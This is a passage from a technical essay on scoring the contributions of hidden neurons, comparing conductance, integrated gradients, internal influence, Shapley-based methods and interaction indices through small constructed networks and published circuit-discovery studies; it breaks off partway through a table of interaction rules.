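∂G/∂h₁ (h₁, h₁) − ∂G/∂h₁ (h₁, h₁²) = ∫ ∂²G/∂h₁∂h₂ dh₂, with h₂ running from h₁² to h₁.

When we integrate both sides over h₁ from 0 to 1, the left side becomes neuron 1's straight-line score minus its conductance, and the right side becomes the integral of the mixed second derivative over the region between the two paths. For G = h₁h₂, that derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference equals the region's area, 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

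The mixed second derivative measures how much raising one neuron's activation changes the effect of the other. Its integral over the rectangle from b to h is the pairwise interaction I from the two-player game. If the derivative never changes sign, switching from one monotone path to another therefore changes a neuron's score by at most |I|. In that game I is 2, which is why neuron 1's possible scores range from 1 to 3.

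If no pair of neurons interacts anywhere in the region, G is a sum of separate functions of the individual activations, and every path gives the same scores. This holds no matter how nonlinear the separate functions are, as in h₁⁵ + h₂². If some pair does interact, there are always two paths that give different scores. The total is still the same because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, it depends only on the endpoints.

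Conductance and the straight-line score can agree even when the neurons interact. If both neurons had activation x, the curve would lie on the straight line and both methods would give each neuron ½, even though the output would still be a product. The two methods can also agree because positive interaction in one part of the area cancels negative interaction in another.

In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero except at the creases, where the slopes jump. For example, max(h₁ + h₂ − 1, 0) stays at zero until the activations sum to 1. The straight line crosses this crease when both activations are ½, so each neuron gets a score of ½. The curve crosses it when t + t² = 1, at t ≈ 0.62. From there, neuron 1's activation rises by 0.38 and neuron 2's by 0.62, and these increases are their conductances.

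### Which path suits a hidden layer

If the layer's activations count as inputs, the uniqueness theorems favour the straight line. There are two practical arguments for the curve.

First, the network actually produces the activations on the curve. In the example, the straight line passes through (½, ½), but no input gives those activations, because h₂ is ¼ whenever h₁ is ½. Li and Janson's objection to artificial activations in ablation applies to such points too. The curve only reduces the problem, because the inputs along it, such as darkened photographs, may be unlike anything in the training data.

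The other argument is about where to cut the network. If the squaring is moved above the cut, the layer holds h₁ = x and u = x, and the output is h₁u². Neuron 1's activation and its effect on the output are unchanged, yet its straight-line score falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Its conductance is 1/3 under both cuts, because conductance depends only on the neuron's activation and the output's slope with respect to it as the input moves.

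But conductance has its own weakness. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the curve needn't be monotone, and their characterization of path methods by non-decreasing positivity covers only monotone paths. Let h₁ = x and h₂ = 4x(1 − x), with G = h₁h₂ again. As x goes from 0 to 1, neuron 2 rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The final output is 0, and ablating either neuron leaves it at 0, but the conductances are 2/3 and −2/3. Neuron 2 gets a negative score even though it ends at its baseline, while the straight-line path gives both neurons 0.

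Whether this can happen depends on depth. In the first hidden layer of a simple ReLU network, each neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate as the input moves, so its activation can't reverse direction. From the second hidden layer onwards, it can. The curve in the first layer can still be very different from the straight line, since neurons may switch on at different points, but it can't produce scores of this kind.

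Conductance therefore measures how much of the input's effect passed through a neuron along the path from z to x, while the straight-line score divides up what the layer's final activations produce, regardless of how the lower layers computed them. The straight line seems the more direct choice for deciding what a neuron contributes within its layer, provided that G behaves sensibly at activations the network never produces.

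### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a third score, which averages a neuron's slope over a chosen distribution P of inputs:

Jᵢ = average over inputs x drawn from P of ∂G/∂hᵢ (H(x)).

Internal influence depends on a chosen distribution of inputs, which can be a single picture, all pictures of cats, or the points on the line between a baseline and an input. With the last choice, the formula resembles integrated gradients but leaves out how much the neuron's activation changed.

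Leino and colleagues first show that, for inputs, an average slope is the only measure that satisfies three axioms. One of these says that in a linear model an input's score is its coefficient. They then extend the result to hidden neurons with two more:

- Slice invariance: a neuron's score doesn't depend on where one cuts the network, as long as the neuron computes the same thing and the output depends on it in the same way.
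- Preprocessing: suppose one input can be calculated exactly from the others. If a neuron calculates it and replaces it, the neuron gets the score that the input had.

The proof uses a cut that passes all the inputs through unchanged and adds only neuron i. Slice invariance means that neuron i has the same score under this cut as under the original one. Preprocessing means that this score equals the score of an extra input that always has the neuron's value, which is an average slope by the result for inputs.

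Slice invariance is an attractive condition. Conductance satisfies it, but the straight-line score does not, as moving the squaring above the cut showed. So the condition that leads to internal influence rather than conductance is the one on linear models. Leino and colleagues credit a variable with its coefficient, while Dhamdhere and colleagues credit it with the coefficient times the change in the variable.

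Dhamdhere and colleagues object with a very small network. A neuron computes y = f(x) = −x, and the output is y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The neuron is the only one in its layer, so it must be responsible for the whole fall, and its conductance is −1. But the slope of the output with respect to y is +1 everywhere, so the neuron's internal influence is +1 for any distribution. They report that such sign errors also occurred in a real network for classifying the sentiment of reviews.

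Leino and colleagues replied that influence and attribution differ. Influence measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, and raising y does raise the output. They found it hard to see why influence scores should sum to the change in output, and pointed to Straffin's work on two power indices in game theory, only one of which is complete. The appropriate index depends on how statistically independent the players are.

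That is a fair defence of +1 as a sensitivity, but +1 has the wrong sign as a measure of what the neuron contributed to this output. Internal influence also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but halves the neuron's internal influence. Its conductance stays the same, because its activation changes by twice as much.

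### The score used in circuit discovery

Multiplying the average slope by the neuron's total change corrects the sign and the scale. The result is a common score in circuit discovery, the search for a small set of components and connections that reproduces a language model's behaviour on a task. Researchers in that field usually call the score integrated gradients. But it isn't complete, because it averages slopes along the curve as if the activation changed at a constant rate, which is true only on the straight line.

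| Score for G = h₁h₂ with h₁ = x, h₂ = x² | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Straight line in activation space | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Total change × average slope on the curve | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared this last score with conductance. They proposed a condition called additive order preservation, which applies when the output is a sum of separate branches. It requires the branch whose ablation changes the output more to have the larger absolute score. They proved that conductance satisfies this condition and that the circuit-discovery score doesn't.

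A failure is easy to construct. Suppose one branch contributes y² with y = x², and another contributes 0.9w with w = x. As x goes from 0 to 1, ablating the first changes the output by 1 and ablating the second changes it by 0.9. The first branch's slope with respect to y is 2x², which averages 2/3 over this range, so it scores 2/3 and the second scores 0.9, reversing the order. The conductances are 1 and 0.9. Integrating along a true straight line in activation space also gives 1 and 0.9, because the branches don't interact, so the theorem is not an argument against Aumann–Shapley attribution itself.

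To test how much the difference matters, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, found a circuit from each sample, and measured how many connections the circuits shared. They repeated this for two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, another family of language models, on three tasks. Circuits based on conductance overlapped more than those based on the older score in some cases and about equally in others, so conductance sometimes made circuits more repeatable. There is no sign that it made them more accurate, since both kinds of circuit reproduced the models' behaviour comparably well.

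Arora and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the neurons of language models by interpolating activations instead of inputs. Their formula moves one neuron from its value on a contrasting sentence to its value on the actual sentence. Read literally, the formula holds everything else fixed, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the integral equals the neuron's leave-one-out effect. It becomes an Aumann–Shapley attribution only if the whole layer moves together. "Integrated gradients" for hidden neurons may therefore refer to any of several scores, which will differ when neurons interact.

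### Why scores from different layers are hard to compare

The conductances in each layer sum to F(x) − F(z), the whole change in output. Dhamdhere and colleagues examined nine layers of an image network, so the scores in those layers together sum to nine times that change. Adding the score of a neuron in layer 3 to that of a neuron in layer 7 doesn't give their joint contribution, because part of the effect may have passed through both. Ranking neurons from different layers in one list is also questionable, because a layer with few neurons has a higher average score than a layer with many, even if both carry the same information.

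If the baselines aren't the activations on a baseline input, attributions in different layers may not sum to the same total. Suppose each layer's baseline is its mean activation over the dataset. A neuron's activation is −1 on half the dataset and 1 on the other half, and the next layer applies ReLU to it and passes the result to the output. The first layer's mean activation is 0, which ReLU maps to 0, but the next layer's mean activation is ½. For an input with activation 1, the attributions therefore sum to 1 in the first layer and only ½ in the second. Zero baselines can cause the same mismatch, because some activation functions don't map 0 to 0. The sigmoid, for example, maps it to ½. Conductance avoids the mismatch by using the same baseline input throughout, so that each layer's baseline produces the next layer's.

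Residual connections cause a further problem. In a transformer, each attention block or MLP adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which carries everything from earlier blocks forward. The neurons of one MLP therefore hold only part of the signal, and dividing the whole output requires including the part that bypasses them. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with cuts through a small transformer, where each cut crosses a set of connections that is necessary and sufficient for producing the output.

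How one treats the bypass affects the neurons' scores. In the product example, let the first factor, x, be the bypass and the second, x², be the only neuron in the layer. If the bypass moves with the input, the neuron's conductance is 2/3 and the bypass accounts for the other 1/3. If the bypass is fixed at its actual value of 1, the output equals the neuron's activation, and the neuron's score is 1. Fixing the bypass gives the neurons all of their joint effect with the rest of the network. The scores within the layer are complete, but they add up to the leave-one-out effect of the whole layer.

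### One game for each layer or one for the whole network

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, avoid adding up layers by treating all the neurons as players in a single game. The players are the 17,216 filters of the image network Inception-v3, and v(S) is the network's performance when only the filters in S are working. They fixed each absent filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. The resulting Shapley values add up across the whole network, so one can compare filters near the input with filters near the output on a common scale.

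Their argument for using a single game across layers is that treating one layer's neurons as inputs ignores interactions with neurons in other layers, such as redundancy. Suppose a neuron a in one layer reaches the output through a residual connection, a neuron b in a later layer detects the same thing independently, and the output is 1 if either is on. If each layer is a separate game, with everything outside the layer left running, both neurons score 0, whereas a single game gives each ½.

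A drawback of the single game is that a neuron's score depends on how many steps a computation is spread over, which may have little to do with how important each step is. Suppose neuron a feeds neuron b, b feeds the output, and each neuron copies the value it receives. Layer-by-layer attribution gives both a score of 1. In the single game, each gets 1/2 because the output requires both. If a third neuron that copies b is added between b and the output, the network computes the same function, but each neuron in the chain now gets 1/3.

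A game over the whole network also involves states even more artificial than those on a straight line through one layer. When filters are added in a random order, the first ones join a network in which almost everything is at its mean. Ghorbani and Zou found that performance is negligible in these states and saved computation by counting the marginal contributions there as zero. Nearly all the credit therefore comes from the later part of each order, when most of the network is already working. This makes the scores somewhat more realistic, but they provide little information about what small groups of filters can do by themselves.

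### The Local Interaction Basis

Another way to handle several layers is to score each connection between neighbouring layers. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses straight-line attribution to divide the value of a single feature in the next layer, rather than the final output, among the features of the current layer. Repeating this for every feature gives a weighted graph of the whole network.

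Their set-up deals with the baseline and residual problems. They used zero as the baseline and represented each bias as the weight on an extra activation that is always 1, so that setting every activation to zero, including the extra one, gives zero in the next layer. For any input, the scores of the edges into a feature then sum to the feature's value. They also rewrote the transformer so that every layer receives the residual stream and passes it on, so no connection bypasses the graph.

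The features are directions in activation space instead of neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that single neurons often mix several functions, and chose new axes for each layer in two steps:

1. Find the principal components of the activations over a dataset, which are the perpendicular directions that account for most of their variation. Drop the directions that hardly vary and rescale the rest to equal variance.
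2. Working backwards from the output, calculate how sensitive the next layer's features are to each direction. Rotate the axes to line up with the directions of greatest sensitivity, drop those that have no effect, and scale the rest by how much they matter.

They hoped that in these coordinates each feature would affect only a few features in the next layer. They call the edge weights interactions, but the word has a different meaning here. An edge weight measures how strongly one feature affects another in the next layer, and it can be large even if all the effects simply add up.

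In a ReLU layer, the edge weights can miss joint effects entirely. If biases are treated as activations and the baseline is zero, a ReLU neuron that is off at the end of the straight-line path is off all along it, so its incoming edges score 0. For example, max(h₁ − 2h₂, 0) is 0 when both activations are 1, and both edges score 0, but ablating h₂ would raise the value to 1. An input that matters because it suppresses a neuron therefore gets no edge on the examples where it keeps that neuron off.

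Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the new axes helped by comparing them with plain principal components. They removed the weakest edges first and counted how many edges were needed to preserve the network's performance. The results were good for one small network, mixed for another and mostly negative for language models.

| Network | Edges needed, compared with principal components | Other findings |
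|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, five training runs | Fewer across attention in all five runs; fewer across the MLP in three of five | Fewer irrelevant features; modules found in some runs but not reliably |
| Image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, five training runs | Fewer in every layer and every run | One direction per layer separates animals from vehicles |
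| GPT2-small | Slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results | Most features not interpretable; no evidence of modules |
| TinyStories-1M, a very small language model | Consistently fewer across attention and MLP layers | No evidence of modules |

The result was clearest for the image classifier, where about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their interpretation of the animal–vehicle direction by setting it, for each picture, to the average value for the correct category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that later layers use the direction for that distinction. But the network was a weak classifier and probably relied on simple cues such as colour and brightness.

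In GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the edges under either set of axes before the loss rose by 0.1, which they considered a relatively large increase. The first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but principal components gave much the same result. They concluded that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models. They suspect that these models represent more features than a layer has dimensions. If so, no set of perpendicular axes can include one for every feature.

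These experiments don't settle whether the attribution rule was at fault, because both sets of axes used the same rule and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't compare it with any other. Even with ideal axes, a single weight per edge can't show joint effects, just as a single score per neuron can't.

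## Constructed networks in which early features combine

In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand what each neuron contributes, so a misleading score is hard to recognise. The examples below avoid this problem by using small networks with known formulas. Every neuron has a baseline of 0 and, unless otherwise stated, an activation of 1.

### Four functions of two neurons

Let a and b be the activations of two neurons in the same layer. The table compares their average with three logic gates. AND is 1 when both neurons are on, OR is 1 when at least one is on, and exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one is on. All four functions are symmetric in a and b, so the three middle columns apply to either neuron.

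| Function | Output with both on | Effect of one neuron alone | Aumann–Shapley score | Leave-one-out effect | Interaction of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, (a + b)/2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| AND, ab | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| OR, a + b − ab | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or, a + b − 2ab | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Each neuron has a score of ½ for the average, AND and OR. But ablating one neuron halves the average, reduces AND to 0 and leaves OR unchanged. For exclusive-or, both scores are 0, although ablating either neuron raises the output from 0 to 1.

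In the first three rows the total is 1, so any complete rule that treats the neurons alike must give each of them half, whether or not it uses the straight path. The Shapley value gives the same scores in all four rows.

Along the straight path, both activations equal the dimmer setting t. The slope of the output with respect to a is then ½ for the average, t for AND, 1 − t for OR and 1 − 2t for exclusive-or. In each case, the slope changes linearly from neuron a's effect alone to its leave-one-out effect, so the score is the midpoint of the two. The interaction I is the leave-one-out effect minus the effect alone, so for these functions a neuron's effect alone is its score minus I/2, and its leave-one-out effect is its score plus I/2.

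Examining the slope along the whole path, rather than only its integral, would distinguish the four functions but wouldn't identify interactions. For (a² + b²)/2, the slope with respect to a is t, the same as for AND, even though the two neurons don't interact and ablating one only halves the output.

Simple ReLU networks can compute the same gates without multiplying activations. A single ReLU neuron computes AND as max(a + b − 1, 0), and another gives OR as 1 − max(1 − a − b, 0). Subtracting twice the AND neuron's output from a + b gives exclusive-or. Every entry in the table stays the same for these networks.

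A different baseline makes some of the scores differ, but this is because the output then rises by different amounts, not because the scores reflect interactions. Suppose each neuron is on for half the inputs and its baseline is its mean, ½. The output then rises by ½ for the average, ¾ for AND and ¼ for OR, so the scores are ¼, ⅜ and ⅛. If we multiply the AND output by 2/3 and the OR output by 2, all three scores become ¼, while the leave-one-out effects are ¼, ⅓ and 0.

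In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) use exclusive-or to argue for scoring interactions. They applied integrated gradients to a neural network that computes exclusive-or from two inputs, and each input scored zero both when the two were off and when they were on. Inputs that are off are at their baselines and have no effect, but when both are on, each would have raised the output by itself and together they cancel. The network's output is flat around every data point, so second derivatives there are zero and don't reveal the interaction either. A neuron that scores zero may therefore still have an effect, because the dummy axiom guarantees only that neurons with no effect score zero.

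### Removing a component and restoring it

Researchers already run experiments on language models that distinguish AND from OR. In activation patching, they replace an activation from a run on one prompt with the corresponding activation from a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish noising, which inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the original prompt, from denoising, which does the reverse. If the corrupted prompt supplies the baseline, noising one component measures its leave-one-out effect, and denoising it measures the effect of restoring it alone.

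With an AND gate, noising either component changes the output, but denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. With an OR gate, only denoising detects the two components. An experimenter who uses only noising or only denoising can therefore miss a whole class of components. Using both also makes it possible to compute the interaction of a pair from the difference between the two results.

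In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up example of an AND gate, a model uses components at different depths to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when both words are present. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. But of these, only the neuron restores the answer when denoised alone, because its activation already combines the information from the earlier components.

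OR gates correspond to backup components, which take over when another component fails. In practice the backup is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups made up for about 70% of the original component's contribution. Suppose the original supplies 1 alone, the backup supplies 0.7 alone, and the two together supply 1. The original and the backup then have leave-one-out effects of 0.3 and 0, and Shapley values of 0.65 and 0.35.

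Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for logic gates among the connections of GPT-2-small. They classed a connection as part of an AND gate if they found it only by noising, part of an OR gate if they found it only by denoising, and additive if they found it by both. Then, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, they removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component.

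| Type of gate | Removing one connection | Removing two connections |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Changes the output | Changes it by a similar amount |
| OR | Has little effect | Can disable the gate |
| Additive | Changes the output | Changes it much more |

The effects of removing one connection follow largely from how Chen and colleagues had sorted the connections, so comparing the removal of one connection with the removal of two is more informative. They also found that AND gates usually joined components with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined components with the same function. One would expect this if the gates are real. But these connections are between attention heads and MLP blocks, not neurons. The additive gates also contributed considerably more to the output than the other two types, and the relative numbers of the three types depended heavily on the search method.

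### Unequal shares

Unequal scores are ambiguous in the same way. The Aumann–Shapley rule divides a product in proportion to the exponents, so for F = ab² it gives a a score of 1/3 and b a score of 2/3. The additive function a/3 + 2b/3 has the same scores. Ablating either neuron removes the product's whole output, but only that neuron's share of the sum.

The larger share for b reflects F's greater sensitivity to b. Lowering b by 10% reduces F by 19%, while lowering a by 10% reduces it by 10%. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) treats dividing a joint effect according to its form as an advantage over the Shapley value's equal division, which it describes as unsophisticated and intuitively incorrect.

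Whether the equal division is incorrect depends on the question. The unequal shares are more informative about which neuron's level matters more. Equal shares seem better for deciding which neuron the output could do without, because there is no output without both. If both neurons are only ever fully on or fully off, ab² and ab are equal at every activation the network produces, so the difference between a score of ½ and one of 2/3 comes entirely from intermediate activations that never occur.

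### Edges, corners and a square

A slightly larger network shows how joint effects can accumulate over several layers. Four neurons each detect one edge of a square. In the next layer, two neurons detect opposite corners, each by multiplying the activations of the neurons for the two edges that meet there. The output neuron multiplies the two corner activations.

The output is the product of the four edges, e₁e₂e₃e₄. Its slope with respect to each edge along the straight path is t³, so each edge scores ¼. The output is also the product of two corners, each of which scores ½.

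| Layer | Neurons | Score of each | Sum of scores | Leave-one-out effect of each | Sum of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 4 | ¼ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Corners | 2 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Conductance gives the same scores if all four edges strengthen together as the input moves away from its baseline, so the example doesn't depend on which of the two paths one prefers.

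The edge scores don't show that the square detector activates only when all four edges are present. The other 15 of the 16 on–off combinations give an output of zero. A layer that averaged the edges would also give each a score of ¼, but in that layer each edge would add ¼ by itself. Someone who read the square detector's scores that way would expect it to keep three quarters of its activation after losing one edge, but it would lose all of it.

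Scoring pairs as well would help more with the corners than with the edges. The two corners have an interaction of 1 and are the only neurons in their layer. But adding any two edges to a layer that is otherwise at baseline does nothing, so all six pairs of edges have an interaction of 0 there. A pair's interaction is 1 only if the other two edges are already on.

The sums 4, 2 and 1 can be explained by breaking the function into terms. Any function of on–off neurons equals its baseline value plus a sum of terms, each of which contributes only when every neuron in a particular group is on. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe such terms as pure interaction when the group has more than one member. If each term is an ordinary product of its members' values, with none raised to a power, the Aumann–Shapley rule divides it equally among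 its members, whereas a leave-one-out effect credits each member with the whole term. A term with four members is therefore counted once in the sum of the Aumann–Shapley scores and four times in the sum of the leave-one-out effects.

The ratio of the two sums gives the size of the group in this network, but it isn't a general measure of interaction. OR has two positive terms with one member each and a negative term with two members, so its leave-one-out effects sum to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A network that contains both AND and OR gates can therefore have a ratio of 1, the same as a network with no interactions.

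We can also use the network to test rankings that mix layers. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, rank all the neurons of an image network together to select those most important for a given picture. They argue that integrated-gradients scores are comparable across layers because they are complete, and that leave-one-out effects are comparable by definition because each is a change in the same output.

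In the square network, integrated-gradients scores rank the square first, the corners next and the edges last. Keeping only the top three neurons would set the edges to zero, leaving the corners with nothing to detect and the output at 0. Leave-one-out effects do better here, with all seven neurons tied at 1. But they fail with an OR gate, where both neurons rank at the bottom even though removing both eliminates the output. Even when scores are in comparable units, neither ranking is a safe guide to which neurons can be removed.

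### The argument that early layers are harder

If networks generally build large features out of small ones, scores should become less informative towards the input, because the further a layer is from the output, the more of this construction takes place after it. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect deep networks to have many strong interactions because these networks are good at constructing higher-order representations, such as filters, out of base features, such as pixels. In a typical classifier, the score for a label is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the neurons in that layer don't interact and the different rules agree.

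The chain rule shows how interactions pass down from one layer to another. For early neurons eᵢ and eⱼ that feed later neurons cₖ and cₗ,

∂²F/∂eᵢ∂eⱼ = Σₖ ∂F/∂cₖ × ∂²cₖ/∂eᵢ∂eⱼ + Σₖ Σₗ ∂²F/∂cₖ∂cₗ × ∂cₖ/∂eᵢ × ∂cₗ/∂eⱼ.

The first sum contains interactions that arise between the two layers, such as those between two edges of the same corner. The double sum contains interactions that arise after the later layer, such as those between edges of different corners, which interact because the corners do. Its terms with k = l matter too. If a later neuron adds two early ones and the output is the square of that sum, the early neurons interact even though the later neuron is the only one in its layer.

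In the square network, each edge feeds only one corner and all the terms are positive, so moving towards the input can only add interactions. This makes the argument for early layers look stronger than it is, because neurons in real networks share their inputs.

*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018) offers some indirect support. Amjad, Liu and Geiger found that in small networks, single neurons mostly carry more information about the label in deeper layers. They suggest that in shallow layers one has to observe several neurons together to identify the label. But those neurons need not interact, because a weighted sum of a thousand weak clues can identify a label reliably even when each clue is nearly useless alone.

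### Interactions that appear only later

Suppose two later neurons, p and q, each copy an early neuron x, and the output is their product, pq. The early layer contains only x, so it has no interactions, and x has a score of 1 and a leave-one-out effect of 1. In the later layer, p and q each have a score of ½ and a leave-one-out effect of 1, and their interaction is 1. The score therefore fully describes the early layer but only partly describes the later one, which is the reverse of the square network.

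The interaction still shows up in the early layer as a nonlinear response to x, since the output is x². But a nonlinear response to one neuron is not an interaction between neurons, and it doesn't make credit hard to divide. This remains true if we add other early neurons whose effects on the output are purely additive.

Copies can also be redundant. If the output is instead p + q − pq, ablating x reduces it to zero, but ablating either copy alone doesn't change it.

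The effect doesn't depend on exact copies either. Let two early neurons have activations a = 2 and b = 1, and let the next layer compute p = a + b and q = a − b. The output pq equals a² − b². The early neurons score 4 and −1, which are also their leave-one-out effects, and they don't interact. In the later layer, p = 3 and q = 1, and their interaction equals the full output of 3 because removing either neuron makes the output zero. In the chain-rule formula, the contributions from p and q to the early interaction cancel.

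Combining the two constructions gives a network in which interaction disappears at one layer and returns at the next. Two edges form a corner, the next layer makes two copies of the corner, and the output is the product of the copies. The leave-one-out effects sum to 2 for the edges, 1 for the corner and 2 for the copies. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine how much the neurons in a layer interact, and whether early layers of trained networks are harder to score has to be measured.

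Shared sources are plausible in trained networks. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) found several floppy-ear detectors in the image network GoogLeNet, which seemed to differ slightly in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they detected. These detectors presumably rely on many of the same earlier features. Amjad and colleagues suggest that neurons in deeper layers are more redundant. That finding supports the argument about early layers, but it is also evidence of a difficulty in later ones. The evidence is weak, because two neurons can carry the same information and still have additive effects.

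### Attribution between nearby layers

Olah and colleagues built interactive displays that show how strongly the neurons in one layer support a label or the neurons in another layer. They acknowledged that a function's output might result from nonlinear interactions, and that attribution can then depend on the path. Without interactions between neurons, every path gives the same attribution. A display could show how much the path matters, but they worried more that the choice of path might dominate the result.

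They gave two reasons for thinking that it doesn't. First, they considered attribution between adjacent layers well founded because the mapping from one to the next is essentially linear. Second, for layers further apart, they had found attribution between high-level features and the output much more consistent than attribution to the input. The second reason agrees with the argument that early layers are harder, but they reported it from experience and gave no measurements.

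The first reason concerns the distance between two layers, so it would apply equally at the bottom and top of a network. It holds exactly for the weighted sum a neuron receives, but it is less convincing once the neuron applies its nonlinear function, because a single ReLU neuron can compute AND. For max(a + b − 1, 0), the interaction between a and b equals the entire output, even though the two layers are adjacent.

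Their own scores would not have directly revealed a path problem, because each score was an activation multiplied by the slope at its actual value, not an integral along a path. For the average, AND, OR and exclusive-or as ReLU networks compute them, this product equals the leave-one-out effect, which is ½, 1, 0 and −1 respectively. It distinguishes the four functions, but it gives 0 to both neurons of an OR gate, and its scores don't sum to the output.

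Short steps still make interactions easier to find. In the square network, attributing the square to the corners and each corner to its edges replaces one interaction among four neurons with three interactions between pairs. Each pair is small enough to test in all four on–off states. But the interactions aren't visible in the scores, which are ½ and ½ at each step, as they would be if the network took averages.

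### Dividing credit and describing a mechanism

A defender of Aumann–Shapley attribution can reply that a score divides credit and isn't meant to describe a mechanism. Sundararajan and colleagues informally defined attribution as assigning the blame or credit for an output, and noted that this definition doesn't refer to implementation details. They also said in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the network's logic. In their work on the Shapley–Taylor index, Dhamdhere and colleagues call attributions quite useful despite their simple form, but note that they don't reveal the network's logic beyond the importance of individual features.

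The reply is right that giving each neuron ½ is not a mistake for AND or OR, since the output to divide is 1 and neither function favours one neuron over the other. Sometimes such a division is enough. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features, where the size of the premium matters and a breakdown should add up to it.

Implementation invariance applies to implementations of the same function, which agree on every input. AND and OR give different outputs whenever exactly one neuron is on, so the interaction that distinguishes them isn't an implementation detail, and implementation invariance gives no reason to accept equal scores for the two functions.

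The reply also suits inputs better than hidden neurons. People who score a hidden layer often want to know what would happen if they removed a neuron, or which neurons a circuit has to include. They can't infer the effect of removal from a score of ½, which is compatible with a leave-one-out effect of 0, ½ or 1. They can't infer which neurons the circuit needs either, because each neuron scores ½ both in an AND gate, which requires both neurons, and in an OR gate, which requires only one.

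Sundararajan and colleagues, much like Li and Janson, distrusted removal experiments because the altered states may be unlike anything in the training data. That is a serious concern for trained networks, but it can't explain why the constructed examples differ in their leave-one-out effects. Their formulas define the correct output in every state, so those differences are real differences between the functions.

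Anyone who defends the scores as a division of credit therefore has to give up the claim that they measure what each neuron does. For a pair of on–off neurons, the baseline output, the two scores and the interaction between the neurons would be enough to recover the output in every state. The four edges have 16 states but only four scores, and each further neuron doubles the number of states. A rule can't score every interaction in a layer of realistic size, so it has to select some groups of neurons and decide what to do with the joint effects of the rest.

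## Rules for scoring neurons and their interactions together

An interaction index scores pairs or larger sets of neurons as well as single neurons. Most indices start from the same account of the joint effects. They differ in how they assign the joint effects of sets too large to have their own scores, such as an effect of three neurons when the index scores only single neurons and pairs.

### One term for each set of neurons

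Any game on n neurons splits exactly into terms like those of the square network, one for each set of neurons. The term for a set S is whatever S produces beyond the terms of its smaller subsets:

a(S) = v(S) − sum of a(T) over all smaller subsets T of S.

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, and mathematicians call the calculation a Möbius transform. In the two-player game introduced at the start, the terms are 0 for the empty set, 1 and 2 for the single players, and 2 for the pair. Adding up the terms for S and all its subsets gives v(S), so no information is lost, but there are 2ⁿ terms for n players.

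Harsanyi observed in 1963 that the Shapley value divides each term equally among its members:

φᵢ = sum of a(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain i.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that if a rule can score every set, a(S) is the only score that meets four conditions. The scores must be complete, and a set must score zero if one of its members has no effect. Adding a function for which S scores zero must not change the score of S. S must also score zero if the output stays constant whenever everything outside S is at baseline.

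The proof starts with single neurons and works up to larger sets. When all neurons but one are at baseline, only that neuron can have a nonzero score, so completeness gives it the whole change in output. When all but two are at baseline, the pair's score is the change in output minus the two neurons' individual scores. Larger sets follow the same pattern. The theorem also covers intermediate activations, where each term is a function instead of a number. For h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₁²h₂, the pair's term is 2h₁²h₂.

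The fourth condition makes the description depend heavily on the baseline. An AND gate with ten neurons has one nonzero term, while an OR gate with ten neurons has 1,023, because every nonempty set gets +1 if its size is odd and −1 if it is even. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) avoid this by allowing two kinds of term. An AND term contributes when all its members are on, and an OR term contributes when at least one is. They divide the output between the two kinds to keep the terms few and small, so the ten-neuron OR gate needs only one. The Shapley value stays the same, because it divides OR terms equally among their members too, but the number of interactions in a network depends partly on which terms one allows.

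### Four rules for pairs

If F = abc, with baselines of 0 and activations of 1, the only nonzero term is the one for all three neurons, which equals 1. Four well-known rules that score no groups larger than pairs handle this term differently.

| Rule | Each neuron | Each pair | Sum of all scores | Two neurons plus their pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 7/6 |
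| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
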